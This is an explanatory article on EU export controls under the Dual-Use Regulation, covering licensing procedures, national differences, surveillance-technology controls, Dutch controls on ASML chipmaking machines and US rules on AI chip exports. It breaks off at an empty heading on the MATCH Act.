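# The EU Dual-Use Regulation and European export controls on AI chips

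## How the EU licenses dual-use exports

Export controls are laws that require a firm to obtain a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The European Union's main law on civil products with military uses is *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), which officials call the Dual-Use Regulation. It applies directly in all 27 member states and contains a common list of controlled items, but the member states decide on the licences. A French exporter applies to a French authority and a Finnish exporter to a Finnish one, and the two may get different decisions. The same division of powers applies to controls on the chips that train and run large AI models, and on the machines that make those chips.

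Dual-use items are goods, software or technology with both civil and military uses. The Regulation includes anything that could help make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles that carry them. The category is wide. *Implementing the 2021 Recast of the EU Dual-Use Regulation* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2021), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), mentions software for self-driving cars and chemicals for making toothpaste.

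Governments license dual-use exports partly to meet international commitments. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to control materials and technology for weapons of mass destruction. EU member states took on further duties under the chemical and biological weapons conventions and in the international groups that draw up control lists. The EU also aims to protect regional peace and human rights. But most dual-use exports are harmless, and the EU has long wanted to let those through with little paperwork. Bromley and Brockmann see both the security and trade aims in the law's structure. The EU adopted it as trade policy, which makes it binding throughout the EU, but left licensing and enforcement to the member states.

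### What the 2021 recast changed

The first EU laws on dual-use exports date from 1994. Their successor, Regulation 428/2009, already had most of the current system's main features: a common list, "catch-all" controls on unlisted items, a right for member states to list further items, shared licensing criteria, and general authorisations for low-risk trade. A review began in 2011, the Commission proposed a new text in 2016, and Parliament and the Council of member states agreed on one in November 2020. The resulting act, a "recast" that replaced the 2009 regulation, took effect on 9 September 2021.

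The recast tightened controls on technical assistance, such as training and advice, including when the recipient is a foreign resident temporarily visiting the EU. It created a separate catch-all for surveillance technology (Article 5). It also added general authorisations for encryption products and for technology transfers within a company group, and a licence for large projects. Member states can now act on each other's national lists. The Commission must publish much more licensing data, and licensing offices and enforcement agencies now have a joint forum, the enforcement coordination mechanism.

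Several proposals for a more uniform system failed. The Commission wanted a catch-all decision in one member state to apply across the Union, and the other states to have a right to object. Parliament wanted a 30-day limit on licence decisions and comparable penalties in every member state. Bromley and Brockmann report that the member states resisted all of these proposals. The recast regulation mostly provides for guidelines and exchanges of information instead of the common rules that the Commission and Parliament had sought.

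### An application, step by step

A German firm that wants to export a machine tool to a factory in China must first check whether the tool appears in Annex I, the EU control list, because Article 3 requires a licence for every export of an Annex I item from the Union, whatever the destination. Within the Union, these items move freely, except for a short list of very sensitive ones, such as stealth technology. Sending technology outside the EU by e-mail also counts as an export, as does giving someone outside the EU access to it on a server. Germany's licensing authority, BAFA (2021), warns that the possibility of access is enough, even if no one uses it.

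Annex I lists more than 1,800 items in ten categories, including electronics, computers and materials processing. Most entries reproduce decisions of four international groups: the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group (chemical and biological items), the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement (arms and general dual-use goods). The entries define items by their technical characteristics. As BAFA points out, a customs tariff number therefore rarely shows whether a product is listed, since two products with the same number can differ in the characteristic that matters. Under the general notes to Annex I, a seller cannot avoid the control by building a listed component into an unlisted machine if the component is the machine's principal element and the buyer could feasibly remove it.

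Suppose the tool is not on the list. Article 4, the general catch-all, may still require a licence if the item is or may be intended for one of three uses:

- work on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or on missiles that can deliver them;
- a military end-use in a country under an arms embargo, which includes making, testing or maintaining weapons as well as building the item into them;
- spare parts for military goods that left a member state illegally.

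If the authority informs the exporter of the suspected use, the exporter needs a licence from then on. If the exporter already knows of the use, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. Article 4(3) also lets each state require a licence as soon as the exporter has grounds to suspect such a use.

The military end-use test applies to the firm in the example only if China is under an arms embargo as the Regulation defines one, and on a literal reading it is not. Article 2(19) covers only embargoes imposed by a decision or common position of the Council, a decision of the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe, or a binding resolution of the UN Security Council. The EU's embargo on China, which still stands, dates from a European Council meeting in Madrid after the Chinese army put down the Beijing protests in June 1989. The EU Sanctions Map, an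 online register of EU sanctions, describes it as a political declaration and lists no legal act behind it. On this reading, a firm could sell an unlisted tool to a Chinese arms factory without a licence, unless the weapons-of-mass-destruction test or a national rule prevented it.

Member states probably differ in how they apply the Article 4 catch-all to China. The EU has no detailed common definition of an arms embargo and leaves the meaning to each member state, according to the Government Offices of Sweden in *Sanctions against China*. The research group GRIP, in *China*, adds that the states never agreed on the scope of the 1989 embargo or applied it evenly. SIPRI's *EU arms embargo on China* singles out France and the United Kingdom, then a member, for their different approaches. All three sources describe the embargo on weapons, and they do not establish which authorities count China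 as embargoed when they apply Article 4.

The remaining way to control unlisted items is through national lists. Under Article 9, a member state may ban the export of such items or require a license for it, for reasons of public security, including the prevention of terrorism, or for human rights. It must notify the Commission, which publishes all the national lists together. Germany gives its own entries codes in the 900s. The Bundesregierung's *Einundzwanzigste Verordnung zur Änderung der Außenwirtschaftsverordnung*, an amendment to the foreign trade ordinance, added several emerging technologies. The Dutch controls on chipmaking machines and the Finnish controls on AI chips also began as national measures.

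A national list binds only exporters in the state that adopts it. Under Article 10, once the Commission has published the list, authorities in the other 26 member states may, but need not, require a licence for the same item. They can do so only after telling the particular exporter that the item is or may be intended for a use that threatens public security or human rights.

If the firm needs a licence, the next question is which kind. The values below are for 2024 and come from the European Commission's annual report on the regime, *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council*, published in June 2026.

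| Licence | Who can use it | What it covers | Value in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | One named exporter | One or more items for a single end-user or consignee | EUR 24 billion |
| Global | One named exporter | A type of item, often for several end-users or countries | EUR 36.5 billion |
| EU general | Any exporter that meets the conditions | Items and destinations that Annex II sets out | EUR 9 billion |
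| National general | Any exporter in the issuing state that meets the conditions | Items and destinations that national law sets out | EUR 1 billion |

Individual and global licences normally last up to two years, and licences for large projects normally last up to four. Applicants for individual licences must usually supply an end-use statement. Holders of global licences must normally have their own procedures for screening customers and uses, known as an internal compliance programme. The most important general authorisation, EU001, covers ten friendly countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. It does not cover China, so the machine-tool maker would ordinarily apply for an individual licence.

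An exporter applies to the authority of the member state where it is established, which in Germany is BAFA, and a licence from that authority is valid throughout the Union. Under Article 15, the authority must weigh "all relevant considerations", including international commitments, sanctions, national foreign and security policy (which covers the EU's common criteria for arms exports), and the intended end-use together with the risk of diversion. The article assigns no weights to these, so two authorities can apply it in good faith and reach different decisions on the same export.

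Before it decides, BAFA must check whether another member state has refused an "essentially identical" export, meaning one with essentially the same technical characteristics and the same end-user or consignee. If so, Article 16 requires BAFA to consult that state, which has ten working days, extendable to at most 30, to say whether it considers the two transactions essentially identical. If it doesn't reply, it is taken to consider them different. BAFA may still grant a licence for an export that another state refused, but it must notify the Commission and all the other member states and explain why. The consultation requirement is narrow, and an order from a sister company of the refused buyer may not trigger it.

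Another member state can veto the licence only if the machine tool is in its territory when the firm applies. Article 14 then requires BAFA to consult that state, whose objection is binding. Any other member state that believes a German export would harm its essential security interests can ask BAFA to refuse the licence. BAFA must then hold talks with that state, but the talks are not binding.

### The Commission and the Coordination Group

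The Commission cannot grant or refuse a licence, or overturn a national decision, but it chairs the Dual-Use Coordination Group, in which every member state has a representative. The Group can examine any question about how to apply the Regulation, consult exporters and set up technical expert groups. Neither the Group nor the enforcement mechanism under it rules on individual cases. In 2024 the Group met eight times, on subjects such as the definition of "exporter", transit controls and the re-export of EU goods from third countries, and the enforcement mechanism met six times.

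The Commission can change which exports need a licence, within limits, but it has no say in who gets one. It can amend Annex I by delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block, and it can remove items or countries from the EU general authorisations. After Russia attacked Ukraine, the Commission removed it as a destination from these authorisations, according to the EU's legal database EUR-Lex. Exporters then had to apply separately to fill Russian orders that the authorisations had previously covered. The Commission also issues guidelines, compiles the annual report and runs the encrypted network through which authorities share their licence denials.

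### What the 2024 figures show

In 2024 the member states authorised dual-use trade worth EUR 77.6 billion, up from EUR 71 billion in 2023. The 2024 total was about 3% of all EU goods exports to the rest of the world. The European Commission counts 133,470 authorisations and notifications. Two thirds of them (89,388) were uses of EU general authorisations, which involve no case-by-case decision. Authorities issued 18,549 individual licences and reported 487 denials, worth EUR 0.2 billion.

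That is roughly one denial for every 38 individual licences. The ratio is a poor measure of strictness, because a firm that expects a refusal may never apply, and an authority may let a doubtful application lapse. But it suggests that the regime works mainly by making exporters disclose their customers and attach conditions to sales, and rarely by blocking sales.

China, which is at the centre of the debate over AI chips, accounted for 25% of the value of individual and general authorisations combined, ahead of the United States with 21%. It was also the largest destination under individual licences, which European officials review case by case, with 36% of the value, or EUR 9.6 billion. The figures for individual licences also include brokering and technical assistance.

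Equipment for making and testing semiconductors accounted for 9% of the combined value of individual and general authorisations. General authorisations covered EUR 3.2 billion of this equipment, which is most of the 9%. Trade under general authorisations goes overwhelmingly to friendly countries, with the United States alone taking 55%, so the 9% does not show how much chipmaking equipment Europe sells to China.

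The larger gap is in the global licences, which made up 47% of the authorised value. The Commission breaks down their number by item and destination, but not their value. The number helps little, because one global licence often covers many countries and may state an estimated or open-ended sum. A licence for a few test instruments counts the same as one for many expensive machines. The Commission warns that the ranking of destinations understates Taiwan, Brazil, Singapore and Israel for this reason. Reporting on the use of general authorisations is voluntary, and some breakdowns do not cover all 27 states. Readers cannot work out from the report how much controlled chipmaking equipment, or how many advanced chips, the EU authorised for China in 2024. Authorised value is also only a ceiling on exports, since firms do not always ship everything a licence allows.

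Reported infringements rose from 192 in 2023 to 270 in 2024, and penalties from 122 to 144. The rise could reflect more offences, better detection, or both. Staffing to administer the controls held steady at 415 full-time posts, an average of about 15 per member state.

### How national rules diverge, and whether they should

The European Commission's *Information Note* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 8 May 2026, collects the measures that member states have reported and gives the clearest view of how they differ. Fifteen member states use the option in Article 4(3) to require a licence for an unlisted item once the exporter has grounds to suspect a prohibited use. Eleven do not, including Germany, France and the Netherlands. In Belgium, Flanders and Wallonia apply the rule but Brussels does not.

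A Finnish and a German company could have different duties when selling the same unlisted sensor to the same customer, whose evasive answers hint at a missile programme. The Finnish company must apply for a licence, because Finland's Act 500/2024 requires this when an exporter suspects such a use. The German company need not, because according to BAFA the German duty applies only if the authority has notified the exporter or the exporter has positive knowledge of the use.

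Germany has other controls. BAFA can send a notice at any time, and German law has an extra catch-all for civil nuclear plants in nine countries. Member states can also be strict in one area and lenient in another. The Netherlands has no suspicion rule for exports but controls the brokering of unlisted items, while Denmark has a suspicion rule but does not control such brokering. These differences may be more trouble for a company with offices in several states than a uniformly strict rule would be.

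The argument for leaving licensing decisions to the member states starts from each government's responsibility for its own security. Governments also hold the intelligence and manage the relations with the buyer's country that many cases depend on. The Regulation reflects this by listing national foreign and security policy among the licensing criteria. During the recast, the Council resisted parts of the harmonisation plans, arguing that they would intrude on national competence in licensing. Bromley and Brockmann note that the states differ widely in what they export and in their historical and political ties with the buyers. A common decision would have to override some of those differences.

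Defenders of national licensing can also argue that an authority near a firm is better placed to learn its products, inspect its premises and judge whether it follows its compliance programme in practice. This argument is plausible but largely untested. The law gives national authorities the tools to do this work, and they and other agencies carried out 1,353 compliance audits in 2024, but the number of audits does not show whether they led to better decisions. With so few staff per state, some offices must also lack specialists in fields such as advanced chips.

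The case against has firmer evidence, at least on unevenness between states. Industry associations complained during the review that states interpreted the catch-alls very differently, and the 2026 note confirms that the written rules still differ. Penalties vary even more. Maximum prison terms range from 3 years in Slovakia to 30 years in France, according to Bromley and Brockmann, who attribute the gap largely to wider differences in criminal justice. They also find that states differ significantly in their enforcement capacity and experience.

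Differences between member states matter because the Union is a single market, so a buyer refused in one state can look for a supplier in another. Suppose Finland refuses the sensor. BAFA receives the refusal over the shared network, but the German company has no duty to apply for a licence, so BAFA may never have an application to compare with it. The sale can then go ahead unless an official in Germany connects the Finnish refusal with a German supplier and sends a notice in time. How often such sales go through is unknown, because the licensing figures don't include sales that needed no licence.

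The two sides are partly arguing about different questions, namely who decides on an export and when the exporter must ask. National responsibility for security is a good reason for a Finnish or German official to make the final decision on their own country's exports. It is a much weaker reason for making exporters ask on suspicion in one country but only on knowledge in the other. The member states could adopt a common trigger and still make every licence decision nationally, though the Council rejected the Commission's more ambitious proposal, under which one state's catch-all would have bound the rest. The Regulation requires the Commission to evaluate the whole regime between September 2026 and September 2028, which will reopen the matter.

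## Surveillance technology: the Article 5 controls

Article 5 of the Dual-Use Regulation lets an authority stop the sale of a cyber-surveillance item not listed in Annex I if the buyer may use it to repress or abuse people. Cyber-surveillance items are products specially designed for covert surveillance of people through their information and telecommunication systems. Most other export controls have been meant to protect the exporting country, for instance by keeping weapons from an enemy.

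### From the Arab Spring to the 2021 compromise

During the Arab Spring of 2010 and 2011, press reports revealed that European companies had sold interception systems to governments that were using them against protesters and journalists. *Looking the Other Way* (2026), a Human Rights Watch report on European surveillance exports, describes the cases that followed. In 2013 researchers traced Gamma International's FinFisher spyware to the governments of Egypt, Bahrain, Turkmenistan and Myanmar, although Gamma denied at the time that the products were FinFisher. In 2014 Human Rights Watch documented Ethiopia's use of FinFisher and Italian spyware against opposition members and journalists abroad. In 2021 a Paris court indicted four executives of a French firm formerly called Amesys for complicity in torture in Libya and Egypt. They deny the charges.

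Governments first responded by lengthening the control lists. Between 2012 and 2019 the Wassenaar Arrangement added five categories: equipment that intercepts mobile phones, intrusion software (which includes spyware), systems that monitor internet traffic, monitoring centres where police collect intercepted data, and digital forensics tools. The EU copied each into Annex I about a year later. But the Wassenaar lists describe products in technical detail and change only by consensus, so a new kind of tool can stay off them for years.

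In 2016 the Commission proposed a catch-all for unlisted surveillance technology and an "autonomous" EU list of items that Wassenaar did not control. It also wanted to add human rights to the licensing criteria. Parliament wanted broader controls that covered any human rights violation, serious or not, and pressed for public reporting of exports.

The Council took nearly the opposite position, according to *The new rules for export control of cyber-surveillance items in the EU* (van Daalen, van Hoboken and colleagues, 2021), a study for the Dutch foreign ministry. Several member states argued that any new controls belonged in the Wassenaar Arrangement, and the Council's negotiating text mentioned surveillance items only in the preamble. Industry groups said that an autonomous list would push technology companies out of Europe, that the catch-all was too vague, and that companies could not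 assess human rights as part of everyday sales.

| Proposal | Outcome in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Catch-all for unlisted surveillance items | Kept, as Article 5 |
| Autonomous EU list | Dropped; the Commission publishes a notice if all member states control the same transaction |
| Surveillance technology as part of the definition of dual-use items | Dropped; the Regulation defines it separately |
| Human rights in the licensing criteria | Moved to the preamble, which is not binding |
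| Public reporting on surveillance exports | Kept, with allowance for confidential information |

In *EU Robustly Carry Out New Surveillance Tech Rules* (2021), issued alongside a joint statement with six other organisations, Human Rights Watch welcomed some progress but found that the text fell short of the groups' main recommendations.

### How Article 5 works

A cyber-surveillance item must be "specially designed" for watching people covertly through computer, phone or other communication systems, whether it monitors the data in those systems, copies it or analyses it. Equipment that only jams or damages a network does not qualify. Bromley and Brockmann consider the definition far narrower than the one the Commission and Parliament had sought. Van Daalen and colleagues think the definition could still cover a broad range of technology if authorities read it in the light of European court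 rulings on surveillance.

Three uses can trigger the control. Internal repression, as defined in the EU's common criteria for arms exports, includes torture, summary executions, disappearances and arbitrary detention. Serious violations of human rights are usually systematic or widespread, but a single violation can count if its effect on the victim is severe enough. Serious violations of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, include war crimes and other acts that endanger civilians, prisoners or the wounded. Surveillance is not in itself a violation, and police may tap a suspect's phone if the law provides for it and the measure is necessary and proportionate.

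As under Article 4, a licence requirement can arise in two ways. The authority can inform the exporter, in practice by letter, that the item is or may be intended for one of these uses (Article 5(1)). If the exporter's own due diligence shows that the item is intended for such a use, the exporter must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence (Article 5(2)). The exporter has to report only an intended use it knows about, even though the authority can act on a possible one.

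Article 5(3), like Article 4(3), allows member states to close part of this gap with a suspicion rule. Nine states do so, and Belgium does in part, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026). The nine include Italy, Sweden and Bulgaria, but not Germany, France, the Netherlands or Spain. Six countries, including Finland and Austria, have a suspicion rule for weapons-related uses under Article 4 but none for surveillance. A Finnish company that only suspects its product will be used to track down dissidents therefore does not have to apply for a licence.

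A state that imposes a licence requirement under Article 5 must normally tell the other states and the Commission, unless the transaction is too sensitive. The other states then have 30 working days, extendable by another 30, to give the information "due consideration". They do not have to impose the same requirement. The Commission publishes the item in the Official Journal, with the destinations where appropriate, only if all 27 states notify each other of a licence requirement for essentially identical transactions. Bromley and Brockmann point out that this gives every state a veto. Publication does not automatically add the item to Annex I.

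### An example: facial recognition for a foreign police force

The Regulation required the Commission and the Council to write guidelines for exporters. They did so in October 2024, three years after Article 5 took effect. The Commission issued the guidelines as Recommendation 2024/2659, and the text also appears as the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024).

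In 2020 Amnesty International reported that companies in France, Sweden and the Netherlands had exported facial recognition technology to Chinese agencies with government links. A Dutch company that wants to sell facial recognition software to a police force outside the EU must work out whether the software is a cyber-surveillance item, because it is not listed in Annex I.

Under the guidelines' fairly strict test, a product is "specially designed" for covert surveillance only if that was the main purpose of its development, though it may have other uses. Van Daalen and colleagues had suggested a looser test, based on older Wassenaar drafting rules, under which it would be enough for the design to include particular features for covert surveillance. The difference matters for facial recognition because the same software can often unlock a door, find a missing child or pick out faces in a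 crowd.

The surveillance must also be covert, meaning that people cannot objectively expect it. Cameras filming a public square do not count as cyber-surveillance items, but software that analyses their stored images might. The guidelines are hard to apply to such software. SIPRI doubts that software using plainly visible cameras could meet the test, although many of the most worrying uses of facial recognition work that way. Under the guidelines, however, surveillance in a public place can be covert if someone diverts or processes the data for purposes that the people filmed do not know about. For example, a pedestrian may see a camera without knowing that the police use it to list people who attend protests.

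Whether Article 5 applies therefore depends on what the company built its software to do. It probably covers software built to search police video archives for particular people without their knowledge, but not software built to check identities at border gates. The hardest case is a general face-matching program that the police could use for either purpose. Under the "main purpose" test, it would probably be uncontrolled, however badly the police might use it.

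If the software may qualify, the company should then check the sale for warning signs, including:

- marketing material that promotes the product for covert surveillance;
- reports that someone has misused a similar product for repression;
- a customer with obvious links to a government that has a record of serious abuses;
- a customer that belongs to armed forces or another group involved in an abusive conflict;
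- signs that the buyer may pass the software on to someone else.

It should also read the end-use statement and look into the country's general human rights situation. Findings by UN, EU or Council of Europe bodies carry particular weight, though a violation can be serious without such findings.

If the company learns that the country's police have a poor record but finds nothing about how this force would use the software, it has no duty to notify the Dutch authority, because under the guidelines a theoretical risk is not enough. If the tender asks for a tool to identify members of a banned opposition party, and UN investigators have reported that the force tortures such people, the company can hardly deny that it is aware. It must then notify the authority, and the guidelines also advise companies to discontinue activities that contribute to abuses. If the evidence falls between these cases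 and gives only reasonable grounds for suspicion, a Swedish company would have to apply for a licence, but the Dutch one would not.

The guidelines require companies to take active steps to learn about the risks, so a company cannot avoid the duty by choosing not to check. They do not explain how much checking is enough. Businesses asked for practical examples and case studies when the Commission published a draft in 2023, but the final version has no case studies. SIPRI reported in October 2024 that the catch-all had seen limited use so far, probably in part because exporters were unsure how to apply it. Industry's complaint about vagueness was therefore at least partly right, though companies feared blocked exports and the result seems to be that the control is underused.

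### What the licensing figures show

In 2024, member states received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items to 71 destinations, according to the European Commission. Of these, 233 were for telecommunications interception systems, 46 for communication monitoring software and 18 for intrusion software. Authorities issued 293 authorisations and 13 denials, compared with 330 authorisations and 20 denials in 2023. The Commission considers that the rise in licences since 2020 has ended.

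Authorities therefore refused about 6% of the cases they decided in 2023 and about 4% in 2024. In 2024 they issued one denial for every 23 authorisations, compared with one for every 38 individual licences in other dual-use trade, so officials may look at surveillance exports somewhat more critically. Denials fell from 20 in 2023 to 13 in 2024, but with so few cases the drop could easily be chance, so it does not show that authorities had become more lenient.

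The figures provide little information about Article 5 itself. They combine unlisted items with those on Annex I, which need a licence anyway, and the three largest categories are all on Annex I. They also omit sales of unlisted products for which nobody applied for a licence. The report breaks down applications by item and by destination but gives only totals for the decisions, so a reader cannot tell whether the 293 approvals or the 13 refusals included spyware for a secret police force.

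### Exports since 2021

To fill this gap, Human Rights Watch sent freedom of information requests to all 27 member states. It concluded that member states routinely export surveillance technology to countries with well-documented records of abuse, and singled out exports from Bulgaria to Azerbaijan and from Poland to Rwanda. The Star's *Europe exports spyware to human rights abusers, watchdog says* (2026) reports that the data showed exports from at least six member states. The data did not include the names of the manufacturers or the end-users.

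A month later, Human Rights Watch's *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (2026) provided more detailed evidence. Licensing records from 2018 to 2023 showed that Bulgaria had licensed a company called Circles to export interception systems and monitoring software to 15 countries, including Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Morocco and the United Arab Emirates. The clients included intelligence services, the military and police. Circles did not reply to letters from Human Rights Watch, which acknowledges that the licences do not prove that the company shipped anything. Part of the period predates the current Regulation, which took effect in September 2021.

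These cases test how authorities decide on licences more than they test the catch-all. Interception systems and monitoring software are on Annex I, so Circles had to apply for a licence, and the Bulgarian authorities could refuse. Their duty to consider human rights is weak because, like the other licensing criteria, it has no fixed weight. Human Rights Watch considers this duty too weak to prevent abusive exports and wants authorities to withhold licences when they find warning signs. Halim (2026), in *How European Surveillance Technology Facilitates Repression in Egypt and MENA*, also blames weak EU controls for a trade that continues largely unchecked.

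Responding to the May findings, a Commission spokesperson said that the EU had "significantly strengthened export controls" on these items and that member states are responsible for enforcing them, The Edge Singapore reported. Both statements are true, but neither addresses the complaint that national authorities approve sales to abusive governments. Human Rights Watch published written replies from the authorities in Bulgaria, Poland and Sweden with its report.

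Secrecy is the other point of dispute. Human Rights Watch says that reporting guidelines from January 2024 undercut the Regulation's promise of transparency, and that governments relied too broadly on trade secrets, national security and international relations to withhold data. The Regulation requires states to give due consideration to commercial, defence and foreign policy secrets when they supply data. This could justify withholding a customer's name or the price, but it seems a weaker reason to withhold the number of interception systems a government approved for each country.

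Export licensing has still had some benefits. In *Export Controls and Spyware*, Bromley and Maletta (2025) point out that it creates a record of who exports which tools and where, without which Human Rights Watch could not have discovered the Bulgarian licences. They counted 188 companies worldwide that make cyber-surveillance tools, 51% of them in Europe, which gives European governments considerable influence over the trade. But a government refused by a European supplier can often turn to one elsewhere. Bromley and Maletta also urge the EU to find out whether companies are offering spyware as an online service and how member states regulate such sales.

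### Spain's list and the limits of national action

Spain has put data-retention systems, which store communications data for later use by police and intelligence agencies, on its national control list. Germany did the same in 2015. The Commission's 2016 proposal would have put these systems on the autonomous EU list. Governments have also proposed adding them to the Wassenaar list, so far without success.

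A national listing is much simpler for an exporter than Article 5. A Spanish company can check whether its product matches the entry, and if it does, the company needs a licence regardless of what it knows about the customer. Because Spain has no suspicion rule under Article 5(3), this matters more there. The drawback is that a national list binds only exporters in the country that issued it, unless another state's authority invokes it under Article 10.

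The EU Court of Justice must also decide how far national authorities can restrict exports on human rights grounds. Austria allowed an aircraft maker to export a two-seat plane to Myanmar's air force in 2019 but blocked a similar sale in 2023, arguing that the plane could be used to train military pilots. In September 2026 Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, who advises the court, recommended reading "dual-use" broadly, to take account of human rights violations as well as security, according to Euractiv's *Un avis de la CJUE soutient une définition plus large*. She added that this does not give member states unlimited freedom to restrict trade.

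## Dutch chipmaking machines and the reach of US export rules

The Dutch national list has the most money at stake because of one company, ASML, which is based in Veldhoven and makes lithography machines. These machines use light to project a chip's circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. A finer pattern fits more transistors on the chip. The smallest feature a machine can print in one exposure is roughly k × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (the numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and k is a process factor that cannot fall below 0.25.

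ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use 193-nanometre light and a layer of water that raises the numerical aperture to 1.35, so the smallest features they can print in one exposure are about 36 nanometres. Its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light and can in theory print features of about 10 nanometres. Only ASML makes EUV machines, and the leading AI chips depend on them. A factory without EUV can print finer features by exposing the same layer several times on a DUV immersion machine, but this costs more and causes more defects. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has made advanced chips for Huawei this way.

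### The Dutch controls since 2023

EUV machines were already on the Wassenaar list, and therefore in Annex I. In 2019 the Dutch government, under US pressure, let a licence to ship one to China lapse, and ASML has never delivered an EUV machine there. DUV immersion machines were not on the list, and adding them would have required the consent of every Wassenaar member, including Russia. The Netherlands therefore used its right under Article 9 to control further items for reasons of public security.

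The first Dutch measure followed an unpublished understanding with the United States and Japan in January 2023. It took effect on 1 September 2023 and covered the TWINSCAN NXT:2000i and later immersion machines, along with some equipment for depositing thin layers of material. The main test for the lithography machines was overlay, which is how precisely a machine aligns one exposure with another.

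The rule applies to every destination outside the EU and does not mention China. The trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, gave parliament three reasons for it: to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable military uses, to avoid long-term strategic dependencies, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. Only the first plainly concerns public security, although the second could too.

The government then tightened the controls in three steps:

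- Around the end of 2023 it partly revoked a licence for NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i machines bound for China. Bloomberg reported that US officials had asked ASML to halt some of these shipments.
- On 7 September 2024 it extended the licence requirement to two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i.
- On 1 April 2025 it added certain measuring and inspection equipment.

The 2024 step shows most clearly how US pressure worked. In October 2023, the US had claimed authority over those two models if they contained any US parts and were going to a factory that made advanced chips. The US rule exempted machines from a country that had its own controls on them. By listing the machines, the Dutch government regained the decision over their export, but it had to adopt a control it had not chosen in 2023.

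*EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026) shows that the Dutch list still covered lithography, deposition, etching and measuring equipment, with related software and technology, in July 2026. Spain has its own entries for equipment that makes and inspects chips. There is no public sign that another member state has used Article 10 to require a licence for an item on the Dutch list. That is weak evidence that none has, because the Official Journal of the European Union does not list Article 10 among the provisions that require national measures to be published. Such a licence requirement would have little practical effect on lithography, since ASML exports from the Netherlands, but a larger effect on other equipment and parts that companies elsewhere in the EU also make.

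### One machine under two regimes

If SMIC orders an NXT:1980i for a factory that makes advanced chips, ASML applies under EU law to the Dutch customs office that issues export licences. The foreign ministry sets the policy. Officials weigh the considerations in Article 15 and may refuse, but no published rule requires them to presume refusal, and the EU has no general list of Chinese companies that may not buy dual-use goods. Germany has no formal say in the decision. The German company Zeiss supplies the machine's optics, but these enter the Netherlands freely and do not bring the machine under German jurisdiction.

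Goods that contain American parts can fall under US jurisdiction. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which apply to US-made goods wherever they are. A company that wants to re-export a US-made component from the Netherlands to China may therefore need permission from BIS as well as from the Dutch authority. BIS has two main ways to apply the EAR to goods made abroad.

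The first is the de minimis rule, which depends on the share of controlled US content:

share = value of controlled US parts ÷ value of the finished machine

"Controlled" parts are those that would need a US licence if exported separately to the same destination. For China, the EAR normally apply if these parts make up more than 25% of a machine's value. A $60 million machine with $9 million of controlled parts has a share of 15%, which is below the threshold. For some items, BIS has set the threshold at zero, so one controlled part is enough. BIS used a zero threshold to bring the NXT:1980i under the EAR in 2023.

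The foreign direct product rule can apply even if the machine contains no US-made parts. The item must be the direct product of specified US technology or software, or of a plant or major piece of equipment that is itself such a product. It must also be going to a destination or buyer named in the rule. In December 2024 BIS wrote two versions for chipmaking equipment, one for shipments to China and other countries under US arms embargoes, and one for particular companies. Both can apply to a machine merely because it contains a chip made with US technology, as nearly all chips are, so few modern machines would fall outside these rules.

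BIS exempted exports from the Netherlands, Japan and other countries from these two versions. This exemption is the main reason a Dutch decision is normally enough for the NXT:1980i today. However, the exemption is part of a US regulation, so BIS can remove it without Dutch consent. It also does not cover everything ASML sells, because the company makes the light sources for its DUV machines in San Diego, and spare parts shipped from there remain subject to the EAR.

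If the EAR apply, the buyer's identity matters much more than under EU law. In December 2020, BIS put SMIC on its Entity List, a public register of foreign organisations that need a licence for goods they could otherwise buy freely. For equipment going to a Chinese-owned factory that makes advanced chips, BIS applies a presumption of denial, meaning it refuses a licence unless the applicant can show a strong reason to grant one.

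| | EU regime | EAR |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The exporter's national authority | BIS, with other federal departments |
| What brings an item under the rules | Export from the EU | US origin, US content, or production with US technology |
| Control after the sale | Mainly through conditions in the licence | A re-export may need a new licence |
| Named buyers | No general list | Entity List |
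| Advanced chip factories in China | Case by case | Presumption of denial |

The US design is more uniform and reaches further, but it depends on non-US companies accepting its authority. ASML has strong reasons to accept it, because it needs US parts, has American customers and employs people in the United States. A supplier without those ties would have less to lose by ignoring BIS.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

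The US has also used the EAR to decide how many AI chips European countries may buy. On 13 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It sorted countries into three tiers and split the EU between the first two.

| Tier | EU member states | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
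| First | Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden | Largely unrestricted |
| Second | The other 17, including Poland, Austria, Portugal and Greece | Licences, with a national cap |

The third tier, which included China and Russia, was almost entirely barred. Each second-tier country had a basic cap of roughly 50,000 top-end chips through 2027. Small orders did not count towards the cap, and companies with special authorisations could exceed it. A cloud company based in a first-tier country could get such an authorisation to build data centres abroad, but could place no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one second-tier country.

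The division separated members of the single market. Under EU law, a company in Germany can normally send a chip to its Polish branch without a licence. Under the Diffusion Rule, the same transfer could have needed US permission, because the EAR apply to the chip wherever it goes.

The Commission objected on the day of the announcement. In a joint statement, Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said they were concerned about restrictions on selected member states. They argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk, and should be able to buy American AI chips without limits.

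Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it, so the caps never applied in practice. BIS said the rule was burdensome and had downgraded dozens of countries to second-tier status. It did not commit to treating the EU as a single destination in future.

### The MATCH Act

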